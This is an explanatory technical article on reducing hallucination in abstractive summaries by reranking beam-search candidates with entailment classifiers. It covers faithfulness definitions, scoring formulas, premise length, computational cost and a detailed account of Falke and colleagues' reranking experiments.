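# Entailment-based reranking of beam-search summaries to reduce hallucination

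## Unsupported statements in summaries, beam search and textual entailment

Automatic summarisation produces a shorter version of a document that keeps its main content. Summaries can be extractive, copying wording from the document, or abstractive, rephrasing it. Neural language models write fluent abstractive summaries, but some of what they write has no basis in the document. Entailment-based reranking is one way to reduce such errors. The summariser produces several summaries, and a second model, an entailment classifier, picks the one that the document best supports. The method combines beam search, a standard procedure for generating text, with textual entailment, a relation between two texts that researchers have long trained classifiers to recognise. It also requires a fairly exact definition of an unsupported statement.

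### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the source text supports every statement in it, and factual if every statement is true. A faithful summary can repeat a mistake in the source, and an unfaithful one may add something true that the source left out. Hallucination is content in a summary that the source contradicts or does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant translations unrelated to the source text. The standard account for summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), counts a summary as hallucinated if any span of words in it lacks support in the document. Paraphrases and statements that a reader could infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

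Their running example is a BBC article about the Conservative Party's choice of a candidate for mayor of London. Zac Goldsmith had won the nomination, Labour's Sadiq Khan was likely to be his main rival, and Boris Johnson was mayor at the time. One system began its summary with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents material from the source (Khan and the office of mayor). Another system named the winner as "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic hallucination because the article mentions no Nigel. Extrinsic content can be true, however. A third system correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article did not give the year, and the BBC's own summary also added it.

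Later surveys distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic content slightly differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), for example, defines intrinsic content as content that contradicts the source and extrinsic content as whatever a reader cannot verify from it. By that definition the Khan example is arguably extrinsic, because the article does not rule out that Khan had once been mayor. The summary is unfaithful either way, so the label matters little when choosing between summaries.

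There is more serious disagreement about whether a true addition should count as an error at all. Maynez and colleagues held that hallucinations are acceptable if they are factual and make for better summaries, as when a writer's knowledge of the game enriches a sports report, but they acknowledged that the field had no consensus. For reranking, the practical standard is to count every unsupported addition as an error, because an entailment classifier receives only the source and the summary and so has no outside evidence to distinguish a correct date from an invented one.

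### How often it happens

This research repeatedly uses two collections of news articles. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with short, largely extractive highlights written by people. XSum consists of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. Its summaries are highly abstractive, so, as *Thomson* (2026) notes, word overlap with the article is a weaker clue to whether a summary is faithful. Each XSum summary is the article's own introductory sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat.

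Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles from the XSum test set and had three trained annotators examine five summaries of each, four from neural systems and one from the BBC. They counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word of it as such.

| Source of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with a copying mechanism | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
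| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer initialised from the pretrained model BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists' sentences, in the last row, were about as unfaithful as the machines', though presumably true (the researchers assumed so and did not check). Of the summaries from the BERT-based system, the best of the four, 26.9% were faithful and only a further 7.8% were unfaithful but factual. Roughly nine in ten of its hallucinated summaries were therefore not confirmed as true, so a definition of hallucination that allowed true but unsupported statements would have reclassified very few of them.

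These figures are old and come from small models on an unusually difficult dataset. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested recent large language models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They split summaries into claims and automatically checked each claim against the source alone. Across five datasets and five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the source supported 72% to 80% of the claims. For human-written summaries, the range was 69% to 85%. Human raters in the study scored the models' summaries as less faithful than the human-written ones.

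That is a rate per claim, which does not easily convert into a rate per summary. If each claim had a 78% chance of support and errors were independent, a summary with five claims would be wholly faithful only 29% of the time. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, counted whole summaries and found far fewer with hallucinations than that would imply. They tested 12 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, using a language model as judge. On one set of articles, they found hallucinations in 10 to 22 of 150 summaries per model (7% to 15%). On a second set, made up of articles whose summaries existing hallucination detectors had disagreed about, they found them in 18 to 37 of 72.

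Part of the gap must come from the material, since Liu and colleagues used Chinese web novels, European Union legislation and transcripts of scientific talks. Their checking procedure is also strict, and rejected 15% to 31% of the claims in human-written summaries. The judge that Tamber and colleagues used tends to miss hallucinations, but their first set leaves out articles on which none of the originally annotated models had hallucinated. It seems fair to guess that models of that period hallucinated in about one in ten summaries of ordinary articles, and considerably more often with long or difficult sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a broader test, where the best of 15 models scored 74.2% for keeping long answers, not only summaries, grounded in a supplied document.

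ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, is little help in finding these errors because it ignores the source. It measures how many words and word sequences a generated summary shares with a human-written reference summary. A summary in which a non-existent "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" becomes mayor of London scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, the single-word version, because most of its other words were the expected ones. Across the XSum sample, Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 between ROUGE scores and human judgements of faithfulness.

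### Beam search, and why the most probable summary can be false

A neural summariser writes one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be a piece of a word). At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the source and the words so far. The probability of a complete summary *s* of a document *d* is the product of these steps:

p(s | d) = p(w₁ | d) × p(w₂ | w₁, d) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, d)

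Decoding is the search for a good summary *s* of a document *d*. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) give the usual objective, which is to find the summary with the highest p(s | d). An exhaustive search is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. Beam search approximates it by keeping only the *k* most probable partial summaries at each step, where *k* is the beam size. It extends each of these by one word, keeps the *k* most probable results, and repeats until it has *k* complete summaries.

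Suppose the source is the sentence "The mine's owner said on Friday that the pit may close next year", the summary must have three words, and the beam size is 2. The example below uses invented probabilities and omits words too improbable to affect the result.

| Step | Partial outputs and their probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mine: 0.60<br>Pit: 0.30 | Mine<br>Pit |
| 2 | Mine closes: 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30<br>Mine may: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24<br>Pit may: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21<br>Pit closes: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 | Mine closes<br>Mine may |
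| 3 | Mine closes Friday: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.240<br>Mine may close: 0.24 × 0.90 = 0.216<br>Mine closes soon: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 | Mine closes Friday<br>Mine may close |

The search ends with two candidates, that is, two complete summaries, and together they form the candidate pool. A summariser normally returns the more probable candidate, here "Mine closes Friday", and discards the other. But the returned summary is false. It turns a possibility into a certainty and attaches the day of the announcement to the closure. "Mine may close" is faithful and lost by 0.024. "Pit may", which was also heading for a faithful summary, dropped out at the second step, and beam search never goes back for a partial output that it has dropped. (Real software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, and often corrects for length, because every extra word lowers the product.)

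The probabilities in this calculation come from training, in which the model learns to give high probability to each successive word of the reference summaries. The calculation does not check whether a summary is true or supported by its source. Maynez and colleagues point out that the training objective does not necessarily reward faithfulness, and that a text inconsistent with its source can still have a reasonable probability. If "closes Friday" is a common phrase in news summaries, it will score well whatever the owner of this mine has announced. Training on the references may also encourage unsupported content. A model that imitated the BBC's journalists perfectly would put unsupported content into about three summaries in four, but without the journalists' knowledge. Bad references cannot fully explain the problem, though, because the four systems produced intrinsic hallucinations more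 than twice as often as the journalists did.

A model can also produce a pool of candidates without beam search by sampling repeatedly. Sampling means drawing each word at random according to its probability.

### Entailment and its three labels

One text entails another if a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. The first text is the premise and the second the hypothesis. The order matters: "the pit may close next year" entails "the pit may close", but a reader of the shorter sentence would learn nothing about next year. Researchers usually sort pairs of texts under three labels. With the sentence about the mine as premise, they would come out as follows:

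| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The mine could shut. | Entailment | A reader of the premise would accept it |
| The mine will certainly stay open next year. | Contradiction | It cannot be true if the premise is |
| The mine employs 300 people. | Neutral | The premise leaves the matter open |

An entailment classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs one of these labels or, more usefully for ranking, a probability for each. It is trained on pairs that people have labelled. In MultiNLI (MNLI), the best-known general collection, the premise and hypothesis are typically single sentences. An MNLI-style classifier is trained on such data, whereas an article-summary classifier is trained on whole articles paired with summaries. Either kind can test a summary by taking the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

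A neutral statement may be true, but it is an error in a summary because a faithful summary needs the support of its source. The mine may employ 300 people, but a reader who sees that figure in a summary will assume that it came from the article. Current evaluation practice often makes this rule explicit. For example, under the instructions for an automatic judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence is unfaithful if it introduces information absent from the source, whether or not it contradicts anything. A filter that rejected only contradictions would also have missed most of the hallucinations in the XSum systems' summaries. Extrinsic hallucinations, which mostly correspond to the neutral label, appeared in 63% to 72% of those summaries, compared with 17% to 20% for intrinsic ones.

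The rule can penalize summaries for adding correct background information. One of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used pairs scientific papers with news articles for a general audience, whose writers routinely explain terms from their own knowledge. On this dataset, the human summaries scored below those of all five models when the source was the only evidence, but their scores recovered once the checkers could consult the web. The rule is also hard for language models to follow. In an error analysis of models that look for inconsistencies in summaries, *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that correct additions were the type that all the models missed most often. When annotators replaced these additions with similar but false ones, the models caught 88.1% of them. The models seem to have been partly checking whether a statement was true,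 rather than only whether the source supported it.

Entailment-based reranking uses the classifier to choose among summaries that the summariser has already finished. The system computes a single entailment score for each candidate from the classifier's outputs, with the source as premise and the candidate as hypothesis. It then returns the candidate with the highest entailment score instead of the most probable one. In the example above, that should be "Mine may close".

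## The reranking procedure, step by step

Reranking leaves the summariser unchanged. It requires the source, the *k* candidate summaries with their probabilities, and an entailment classifier. The usual procedure is as follows.

1. Run beam search with beam size *k*, and keep all *k* candidates and the log-probability of each.
2. Split the source and every candidate into sentences.
3. Run the classifier on every pair of a source sentence (as premise) and a candidate sentence (as hypothesis), and record the probability of entailment.
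4. Combine these probabilities into one entailment score per candidate.
5. Return the candidate with the highest score. If several tie, return the one that the summariser considered most probable.

Step 1 takes almost no extra computation, but generation software often returns only the best candidate unless the user asks for more. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of returned summaries equal to the number of beams in its beam-search runs.

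Step 2 is easy to get wrong because some news datasets lack a space after full stops. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a four-sentence passage that NLTK, a common sentence splitter, returned as a single sentence, while spaCy, another splitter, separated it correctly. Such an error lengthens the premise without any warning.

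### The max-then-mean score

The standard formula for step 4 comes from Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, although it did not reduce errors in their own final test. Let the source have sentences d₁ to dₘ and the candidate S have sentences s₁ to sₙ, and let P(d, s) be the classifier's probability that d entails s. The entailment score is then

E(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ P(dᵢ, sⱼ)

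For each summary sentence, the formula takes the highest probability over all source sentences, since one supporting sentence is enough. It then averages these values over the summary sentences, since all of them should have support.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four source sentences and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
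|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The mean of the bottom row is 0.67, and the 0.04 shows which sentence contains the error. When the same classifier received the whole document and summary at once, it gave an entailment probability of 0.91 and so missed the error.

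The formula ignores how the remaining probability divides between neutral and contradiction. That suits summaries, where both labels indicate an error. Some software subtracts the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, but Glover and colleagues found that this lowered balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 69.0%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a method recognises and the share of unfaithful ones; guessing gives 50%.)

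A larger weakness is that the formula checks each summary sentence against one source sentence at a time. Suppose an article contains the sentences "The mine employs 300 people" and "Its owner will close it next year". The summary "A mine with 300 workers will close next year" is faithful, but neither sentence entails it alone, so it would probably score low. Pronouns make this worse. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *FIZZ*, report a case where a passage referred to a man only as "he" and the statement to be checked named him as Chris Gunter. The entailment score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 when they put the name into the passage.

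Taking the maximum can also make a score too high. If the owner announces a closure in one sentence and cancels it in another, a summary that reports only the closure still gets the top score. A single mistaken high probability is also enough to give a false sentence a high score, and such a mistake becomes more likely as the source gets longer. Laban and colleagues therefore trained a small additional layer that uses the whole distribution of scores for each summary sentence, and balanced accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.4%.

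### How much of the source to use as a premise

A longer premise lets the classifier combine facts from different sentences. The simplest choice is the whole article, if it fits. Many classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, and those trained on sentence pairs may perform poorly on premises well below that limit. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, found that performance dropped when premises exceeded about 400 tokens.

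Glover and colleagues compared premise lengths for three classifiers on six sets of human-labelled summaries. The first classifier was trained on MNLI. The second came from work on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult pairs. The third was trained on MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking collection built around small changes in the evidence. They used one summary sentence at a time as the hypothesis, and all figures are balanced accuracy.

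| Classifier | One source sentence | Best few source sentences, joined | Whole article, up to 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 74.3% | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| ANLI | 72.7% | 73.2% | 60.6% |
| VitaminC and MNLI | 75.1% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

For the middle column, they scored each source sentence separately, joined the highest-scoring ones into a premise and ran the classifier again. This can recover a statement that draws on two distant sentences, but only if each sentence scores high enough on its own to be picked.

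The best premise length evidently depends on the classifier. With whole articles as premises, the MNLI model did little better than guessing, while the VitaminC model was at its best. The length of the training premises does not seem to explain this, because premises in ANLI are nearly twice as long as those in VitaminC, by Schuster and colleagues' count. Anyone who changes the classifier should therefore test the premise length again.

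As a compromise, the widely used scorer AlignScore splits the source into passages of roughly 350 tokens. It scores each summary sentence against every passage, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages these scores (*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, 2024). The passage length is limited because a passage and a summary sentence must fit into the model's input together (*Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, 2023). A Russian version overlaps the passages so that neighbouring sentences near a boundary can still appear together, but facts from opposite ends of a long article remain in separate passages (*Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian*, 2025).

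Yang and colleagues' system starts with single source sentences as premises. If entailment is not the most probable label for the best of these, the system adds neighbouring sentences, up to three in all, and keeps the highest score. This raised balanced accuracy from 66.3% to 69.3% on XSum summaries, but by only 0.4 points on CNN/DailyMail summaries, which are more extractive and less often merge sentences.

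### Sentences or atomic facts

A summary sentence may contain several statements, and a classifier can give it a high score even when the source supports only most of them. One solution is to split the sentence into atomic facts, which Yang and colleagues define as short statements with no more than two or three entities. They use a language model to split the sentences, and removing this step lowered their system's average accuracy from 71.0% to 64.7%.

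Splitting a summary into facts introduces its own errors. For example, the language model produced the "fact" that "The mass is a noun" from a sentence about the dimensions of a mass that had risen above sea level. The system therefore discards any fact that the summary does not entail.

Other results suggest that splitting is often unnecessary. When Glover and colleagues divided summary sentences into smaller units by rule, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 71.4%. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small classifier that matched GPT-4 on a fact-checking benchmark without splitting. Its training examples were synthetic claims containing several facts, each of which depended on more than one sentence of the document. Splitting probably serves mainly to compensate for classifiers that overlook details. Whole sentences are the sensible default for reranking, since the splitter would have to process every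 candidate.

### Mean, minimum or product

A summary could instead be scored by its lowest sentence score rather than the mean, on the grounds that every statement needs support. Another option is the product of the sentence scores, which would be the probability that every sentence has support if the scores were true probabilities and errors were independent. Neither condition holds in practice. The table applies the mean, minimum and product to invented scores for three candidates.

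| Candidate | Sentence scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.40 | 0.380 |
| B | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.890 | 0.88 | 0.792 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.990 |

Summary A has a doubtful second sentence and scores lower than B under both the mean and the minimum. C scores higher than both because it has only one sentence and leaves out whatever a second would have covered. The entailment score gives no credit for content. In the example from Laban and colleagues, deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score from 0.67 to 0.985. The deletion improves the summary, but a summariser that had written less from the start would have received the same score.

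The three aggregates have different weaknesses. The mean can hide an error in a long summary. Nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.05 average 0.887, slightly more than ten sentences at 0.88. The mean also rewards padding, since a third sentence at 0.99 would raise A from 0.675 to 0.78. An extra sentence cannot raise the minimum or the product, but the product penalises length heavily. Five sentences at 0.95 have a product of 0.77 and would rank below a single sentence at 0.80.

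With the minimum, one wrongly low score can cause a faithful summary to be rejected. Yang and colleagues, who use the minimum, show a faithful summary of a tweet that their system rejected because one correct fact, that the tweet was about a rocket landing, scored only 0.33. Laban and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 72.1% for the mean and 68.8% for the minimum. Schuster and colleagues, with a different classifier and longer premises, found 73.3% for the mean and 73.5% for the minimum. Both comparisons measured how well a fixed threshold separates faithful from unfaithful summaries, not how well each method chooses among candidates for one source. They give no strong reason to abandon the mean for summaries of two or three sentences, but the minimum is worth trying for longer ones if the classifier rarely rejects correct sentences.

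None of the three choices removes C's advantage. A simple safeguard is to discard any candidate much shorter than beam search's top-ranked one. Another is to include the summariser's own probability in the reranking score.

### Binary labels and ties

The summariser's original beam probability can break ties between candidates with equal entailment scores. *AgreeSum* (Pang, Lelkes and colleagues, 2021) uses it this way for summaries that every article in a small cluster should support. Its classifier takes a whole article as the premise and a whole summary as the hypothesis, and outputs 1 for "entailed" or 0 for "not entailed". A summary's entailment score is the mean of these labels over the articles.

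With one source, the score can only be 0 or 1, so ties are normal. The rule then returns the most probable candidate that the classifier accepts. If the classifier accepts none, every candidate ties at 0 and the rule returns the same summary as ordinary beam search. A system that uses this rule should record when this happens, because it is returning a summary that the classifier rejected.

The alternative is to rank by the full probability of entailment. *Improving JEV Entailment Reranking with Span Readouts and Selective Adaptation* (2026) does this for candidate answers, even when entailment is the most probable label for several of them. This ranking almost never produces ties, and it can identify the least bad candidate when all fall below the threshold. But it also allows a difference as small as 0.97 versus 0.96 to change the summariser's ranking, and that difference may be meaningless.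 Schuster and colleagues warn that their classifier's scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.97 does not mean the classifier is right 97% of the time.

Suppose the classifier in the invented example accepts a candidate if each of its sentences scores above 0.5. It then rejects A and accepts B and C. The summariser's probability decides between B and C, so C no longer wins just because its score of 0.99 is higher than B's 0.89.

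### Adding the summariser's probability to the score

A weighted sum gives the summariser a say in every comparison. There is a precedent in dialogue research, where *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, describes a system that adjusts the model's own score for a possible reply with an entailment term. For summaries, the combined score could be

w × Z(log p(S | d)) + (1 − w) × Z(E(S))

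where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, and Z puts both terms on a common scale. Without Z, the log-probability would usually dominate. Two summaries may easily have log-probabilities of −20 and −24, a gap of 4, while entailment scores can never differ by more than 1. The usual conversion is the z-score, which subtracts the average over the candidate pool and divides by the standard deviation.

The log-probability also needs a correction for length. The table adds invented log-probabilities to the three candidates, uses the mean as the entailment score and sets *w* to 0.5.

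| Candidate | Tokens | Total log-probability | Per token | Z of per-token value | Z of entailment score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −20.0 | −0.50 | 0.98 | −1.34 | −0.18 |
| B | 40 | −24.0 | −0.60 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| C | 15 | −13.5 | −0.90 | −1.37 | 1.05 | −0.16 |

B now ranks first, as it does for any weight between about 0.30 and 0.74. C ranks first again below that range, and A ranks first above it. Total log-probability would have favoured C only because C has fewer token probabilities to multiply. The correction helps only if the summariser assigns the short candidate a lower average probability per token, as these figures assume.

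Soetedjo and colleagues combine two z-scores in this way, although neither is a log-probability. One measures a candidate's consistency with the source, and the other measures its agreement with further summaries sampled from the same model. They tried five weights and settled on 0.75 for agreement. With one of their consistency scorers, however, the best weight was 0.25 on XSum, and on CNN/DailyMail 0.75 did no better than 0, so a weight chosen on one kind of text may not suit another.

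Z-scores exaggerate trivial differences when the candidates are nearly equal. Entailment scores of 0.981, 0.982 and 0.983 convert to the same z-scores as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so their differences get the same weight as large ones. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation avoids this and also prevents division by zero when all the scores are identical.

### The number of classifier calls

With *k* candidates, *m* source sentences and *n* sentences per candidate, the sentence-level procedure makes k × m × n classifier calls. The table gives the count for 16 three-sentence candidates and a 33-sentence article (about three passages).

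| Premise | Hypothesis | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source sentence | One summary sentence | k × m × n | 1,584 |
| One of *p* passages | One summary sentence | k × p × n | 144 |
| Whole article | One summary sentence | k × n | 48 |
| Whole article | Whole summary | k | 16 |

Splitting summaries into atomic facts further increases the number of entailment-model calls. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each, so checking one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls. Checking 16 such texts against each of 33 source sentences would take roughly 14,000 to 22,000 calls, plus the work of splitting the texts into facts.

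Short calls take much less computation than long ones, however, and a graphics processor can run many of them at once. Laban and colleagues timed both approaches on a single processor, using articles that averaged 33 sentences and one summary for each. The sentence-level method handled 435 articles a minute. A whole-document classifier handled 6,200, only about 14 times as many, although the sentence-level method made at least 33 times as many calls. With 16 candidates to rerank per article, the sentence-level method would handle about 27 articles a minute.

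Candidates from one beam search often share whole sentences, so a system that stores the result for each distinct sentence scores it only once. If the 48 sentences in the example included only 12 different ones, the 1,584 calls would fall to 396.

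## Reranking with classifiers trained on general sentence pairs

Falke and colleagues were the first to rerank summaries with entailment classifiers. In an early experiment, the best of their five classifiers removed a third of the errors. They did not have that classifier available for their final test, where reranking slightly raised the share of incorrect summaries. Later papers nevertheless often cite them for the finding that the method does not work.

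### Five classifiers on 107 articles

The researchers first measured how often three summarisers made factual errors on CNN/DailyMail. Nine crowdworkers judged each summary sentence by sentence, with the full article beside it. A summary counted as incorrect, which here roughly means unfaithful, if at least one sentence contradicted the article or added something to it. A system that mostly copied its wording from the article made errors in 8% of its summaries, while two more abstractive systems made them in 25% and 26%. A typical error attached a subject to the wrong part of a long sentence. For example, one summary said that Prince George, not the duchess, was "due to give birth to her second child".

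They reranked summaries from the system with the 26% error rate, which selects sentences from the article and rewrites them. Its variant of beam search produces more varied candidates than the standard one. They ran it with a beam size of 100 on 200 validation articles, sampled five candidates per article, and collected labels for all 1,000 summaries. For 107 of the articles, the five included both a correct and an incorrect summary, so an ideal selector would have made no errors. The beam's own order put an incorrect summary first for 45 of these articles (42.1%).

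They then reordered the candidates by the max-then-mean score, using five classifiers in turn. DA and ESIM were trained on SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. InferSent, SSE and BERT were trained on MultiNLI. The last column of the table adds a sign test to the published counts. The test uses only the articles where reranking replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one or the reverse, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly.

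| Ranking | Training data | Incorrect first choices | Improved | Worsened | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam order | – | 42.1% | – | – | – |
| Random order | – | 50.7% | 16 | 26 | – |
| DA | SNLI | 51.4% | 13 | 23 | 0.13 |
| SSE | MultiNLI | 45.8% | 18 | 22 | 0.64 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 39.3% | 23 | 20 | 0.76 |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 38.3% | 24 | 20 | 0.65 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 28.0% | 25 | 10 | 0.02 |

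Only BERT's improvement, from 45 incorrect first choices to 30, is larger than chance would readily explain. However, BERT was the best of five classifiers, and the simplest correction for five attempts, multiplying its p-value of 0.02 by five, gives about 0.08. Across all 200 articles, the gain was only 7.5 percentage points because reranking could not change the outcome for the 93 articles whose candidates were all correct or all incorrect.

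Random order did 8.6 points worse than beam order, so the summariser's own probability carries some information about correctness. The max-then-mean score ignores that probability, so a classifier has to make up the loss before it can improve on beam order. ESIM and InferSent changed the outcome for 43 and 44 articles, about as many as random order did, for net gains of only three and four.

The classifiers' accuracy on their own test data poorly predicted how well they reranked summaries. SSE was more accurate than InferSent on MultiNLI (73.7% against 70.3%) but reranked worse, and DA increased the errors despite its 86.4% accuracy on SNLI.

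### The final test used ESIM

In the final test, Falke and colleagues used ESIM to choose among all 100 beam candidates for each of 100 test articles, and crowdworkers judged the chosen summaries. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29% after reranking. Reranking improved 11 summaries and worsened 14. If improvement and worsening were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time, so these counts are not evidence that reranking helps or hurts.

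In a footnote, the researchers explain that they did not have the fine-tuned BERT model when they ran this evaluation. The often-cited failure is therefore ESIM's, and the validation results had given little reason to expect better. The test also provides little evidence about MultiNLI, since ESIM was trained on SNLI. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, mistakenly describe it as a MultiNLI model.

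The test was also harder than the validation experiment, because a pool of 100 candidates gives incorrect summaries many more chances to get a mistakenly high score than a pool of five. The test's 100 articles were too few to detect a modest effect. If BERT had been available and had performed as it did on the validation articles, it would have improved about 12 summaries and worsened about 5 (sign test, p = 0.14).

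Later authors have summarised the study in opposite ways, each matching one of its two experiments. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), two of whom had worked on the study, write in *Falsesum* that it "found no improvement in the consistency errors". Maynez and colleagues cite it for the observation that BERT-based classifiers substantially improved reranking.

### Repeating the experiment with RoBERTa

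In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) wanted to repeat the reranking of whole summaries but could not because the data were not yet public. Utama and colleagues later used the 107 articles as one of their benchmarks. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with a similar design, on several combinations of data and averaged the results of five training runs for each. The table gives the share of articles for which a correct summary ranked first, with the 2019 results converted to the same measure.

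| Ranking | Training data | How it read the article | Correct first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam order | – | – | 57.9% |
| BERT (Falke and colleagues) | MultiNLI | Sentence by sentence | 72.0% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | Sentence by sentence | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | In one piece, up to 128 tokens | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | In one piece, up to 512 tokens | 51.4% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI and ANLI | In one piece, up to 512 tokens | 55.8% |
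| RoBERTa | MultiNLI and FactCC | In one piece, up to 512 tokens | 67.3% |
| RoBERTa | MultiNLI and Falsesum | In one piece, up to 512 tokens | 72.9% |

The third row is the closest to a replication of BERT's 14-point gain. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI improved on the beam's order by ten points when it was given the article one sentence at a time, so BERT's gain was probably not due to chance in a single training run. Both results come from the same 107 articles, though, and could still partly reflect that sample.

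The gain disappeared when RoBERTa's input was the whole article at once. Kryściński and colleagues similarly found that a BERT classifier trained on MultiNLI reached a balanced accuracy of only 51.5% at recognising faithful summary sentences when the premise was a whole article. However, they had removed all neutral examples from its training data, which may have made unsupported additions harder to recognise.

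FactCC and Falsesum are artificial training sets made from CNN/DailyMail, in which the incorrect examples are deliberately altered sentences. With Falsesum added to its training data, RoBERTa ranked a correct summary first 72.9% of the time when it processed the whole article at once. That is only about one article better than the original BERT classifier, which was not trained on news summaries but processed the article one sentence at a time. On this small benchmark, training on news seems to have removed the need to split the article without much improving the final choices.

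### Sentence pairs and the reasons for the errors

To examine the classifiers more closely, Falke and colleagues built a simpler task from their validation data. It consists of 373 source sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence about the same content. The classifier only has to give the correct sentence the higher probability of entailment, without searching an article or combining several scores. ESIM put 32.4% of the pairs in the wrong order, BERT 35.9%, SSE 37.3%, InferSent 41.3% and DA 42.6%. Crowdworkers, who set the human benchmark, got 16.1% wrong.

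A good score on the pairs is at most weak evidence that a classifier will rerank well. ESIM scored slightly higher than BERT on the pairs but was much worse at choosing summaries. InferSent scored nine points lower than ESIM on the pairs but reranked summaries slightly better.

One pair shows how confident the classifiers were in their mistakes. The source sentence reports that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had been opened for inspection a day after his death. The correct summary sentence says that the home was built for the couple. The incorrect one says that it "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". The classifiers gave them these probabilities of entailment:

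| Classifier | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 34% | 99% |
| SSE | 54% | 99% |
| DA | 86% | 96% |
| ESIM | 94% | 96% |
| BERT | 99% | 96% |

Only BERT had them in the right order. Even BERT would have accepted the false sentence under any ordinary threshold.

Falke and colleagues offered two explanations. First, the domain changed, since neither SNLI nor MultiNLI resembles the news text of CNN/DailyMail. Second, entailment classifiers rely on shortcuts, above all word overlap. In many training pairs, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is entailed, so a classifier can score well by learning little more than this pattern. Overlap cannot separate the false sentence about the Fraser home from the correct one, because every word in both occurs in the source sentence. This is a serious weakness for a reranker, because a summariser that rewrites article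 sentences will often make errors using only the article's words.

Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, proposed a third explanation, that the premises in entailment datasets are too short to prepare a classifier for documents. This may help to explain the poor results with whole articles, but it cannot explain the errors on the 373 pairs, where the premise was always one sentence. Utama and colleagues also doubt that length is the main problem, because RoBERTa still did worse than the beam's own order when its training data included ANLI, which has longer premises.

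### Later classifiers on the same pairs

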